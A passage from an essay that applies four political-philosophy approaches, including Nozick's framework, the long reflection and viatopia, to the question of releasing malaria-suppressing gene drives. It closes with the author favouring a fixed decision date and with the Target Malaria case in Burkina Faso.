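The four approaches lead to different recommendations about gene drives. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring, but a drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. Researchers hope to use one to wipe out the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. In 2018 Andrea Crisanti's team at Imperial College London reported that a drive had eliminated caged mosquito populations within eleven generations.

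A gene drive trial in the wild might not stay small. If mosquitoes mate at random and the drive works perfectly without weakening its carriers, the share of ordinary gene copies is squared in each generation. If the drive starts at 1 per cent of copies, the ordinary share falls from 99 per cent to about 0.6 per cent (0.99^512) after nine generations. The drive would spread more slowly among real mosquitoes, which might evolve resistance, but a release in one village could still affect a continent.

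| Approach | What it asks about the drive | Likely advice |
|---|---|---|
| Piecemeal reform | Can people test it on a small scale and withdraw it? | Use nets, vaccines and drives that die out first |
| Nozick's framework | Will it affect communities that refused it? | Don't release it until they agree or accept compensation |
| Long reflection | Could it close off humanity's future? | Probably allow it, since it targets only a few species |
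| Viatopia | Will the decision leave people able to choose well later? | Ban it until a fixed date, then decide jointly |

Popper would have approved of the aim but had reservations about the method because it is irreversible. Under Nozick's framework, a single community could block the release for everyone, but refusing also puts its neighbours at risk, since mosquitoes that breed there carry malaria to them.

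Supporters of the long reflection would have to decide whether the gene drive was important enough to postpone. If they waited fifty years and malaria continued to kill people at its present rate, 30 million would die. Viatopia limits these deaths by setting a date for the decision, and researchers could meanwhile keep living colonies of the mosquitoes in case anyone later wanted them back. Charbel Raphael, replying to MacAskill, prefers to combine local experiments, a budget for urgent problems and viatopia as a shared culture. That would be sensible for most inventions, but it doesn't settle whether to release a gene drive, because even a local release may spread everywhere and be impossible to reverse.

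I would favour the fixed date. Drives that die out would be tested first, and the countries where the mosquitoes live would make the final decision. This still depends on who speaks for those countries. In August 2025 the research project Target Malaria released genetically modified mosquitoes without a gene drive near a village in Burkina Faso, after years of seeking local people's agreement. Within weeks the country's military government ordered the project to stop.
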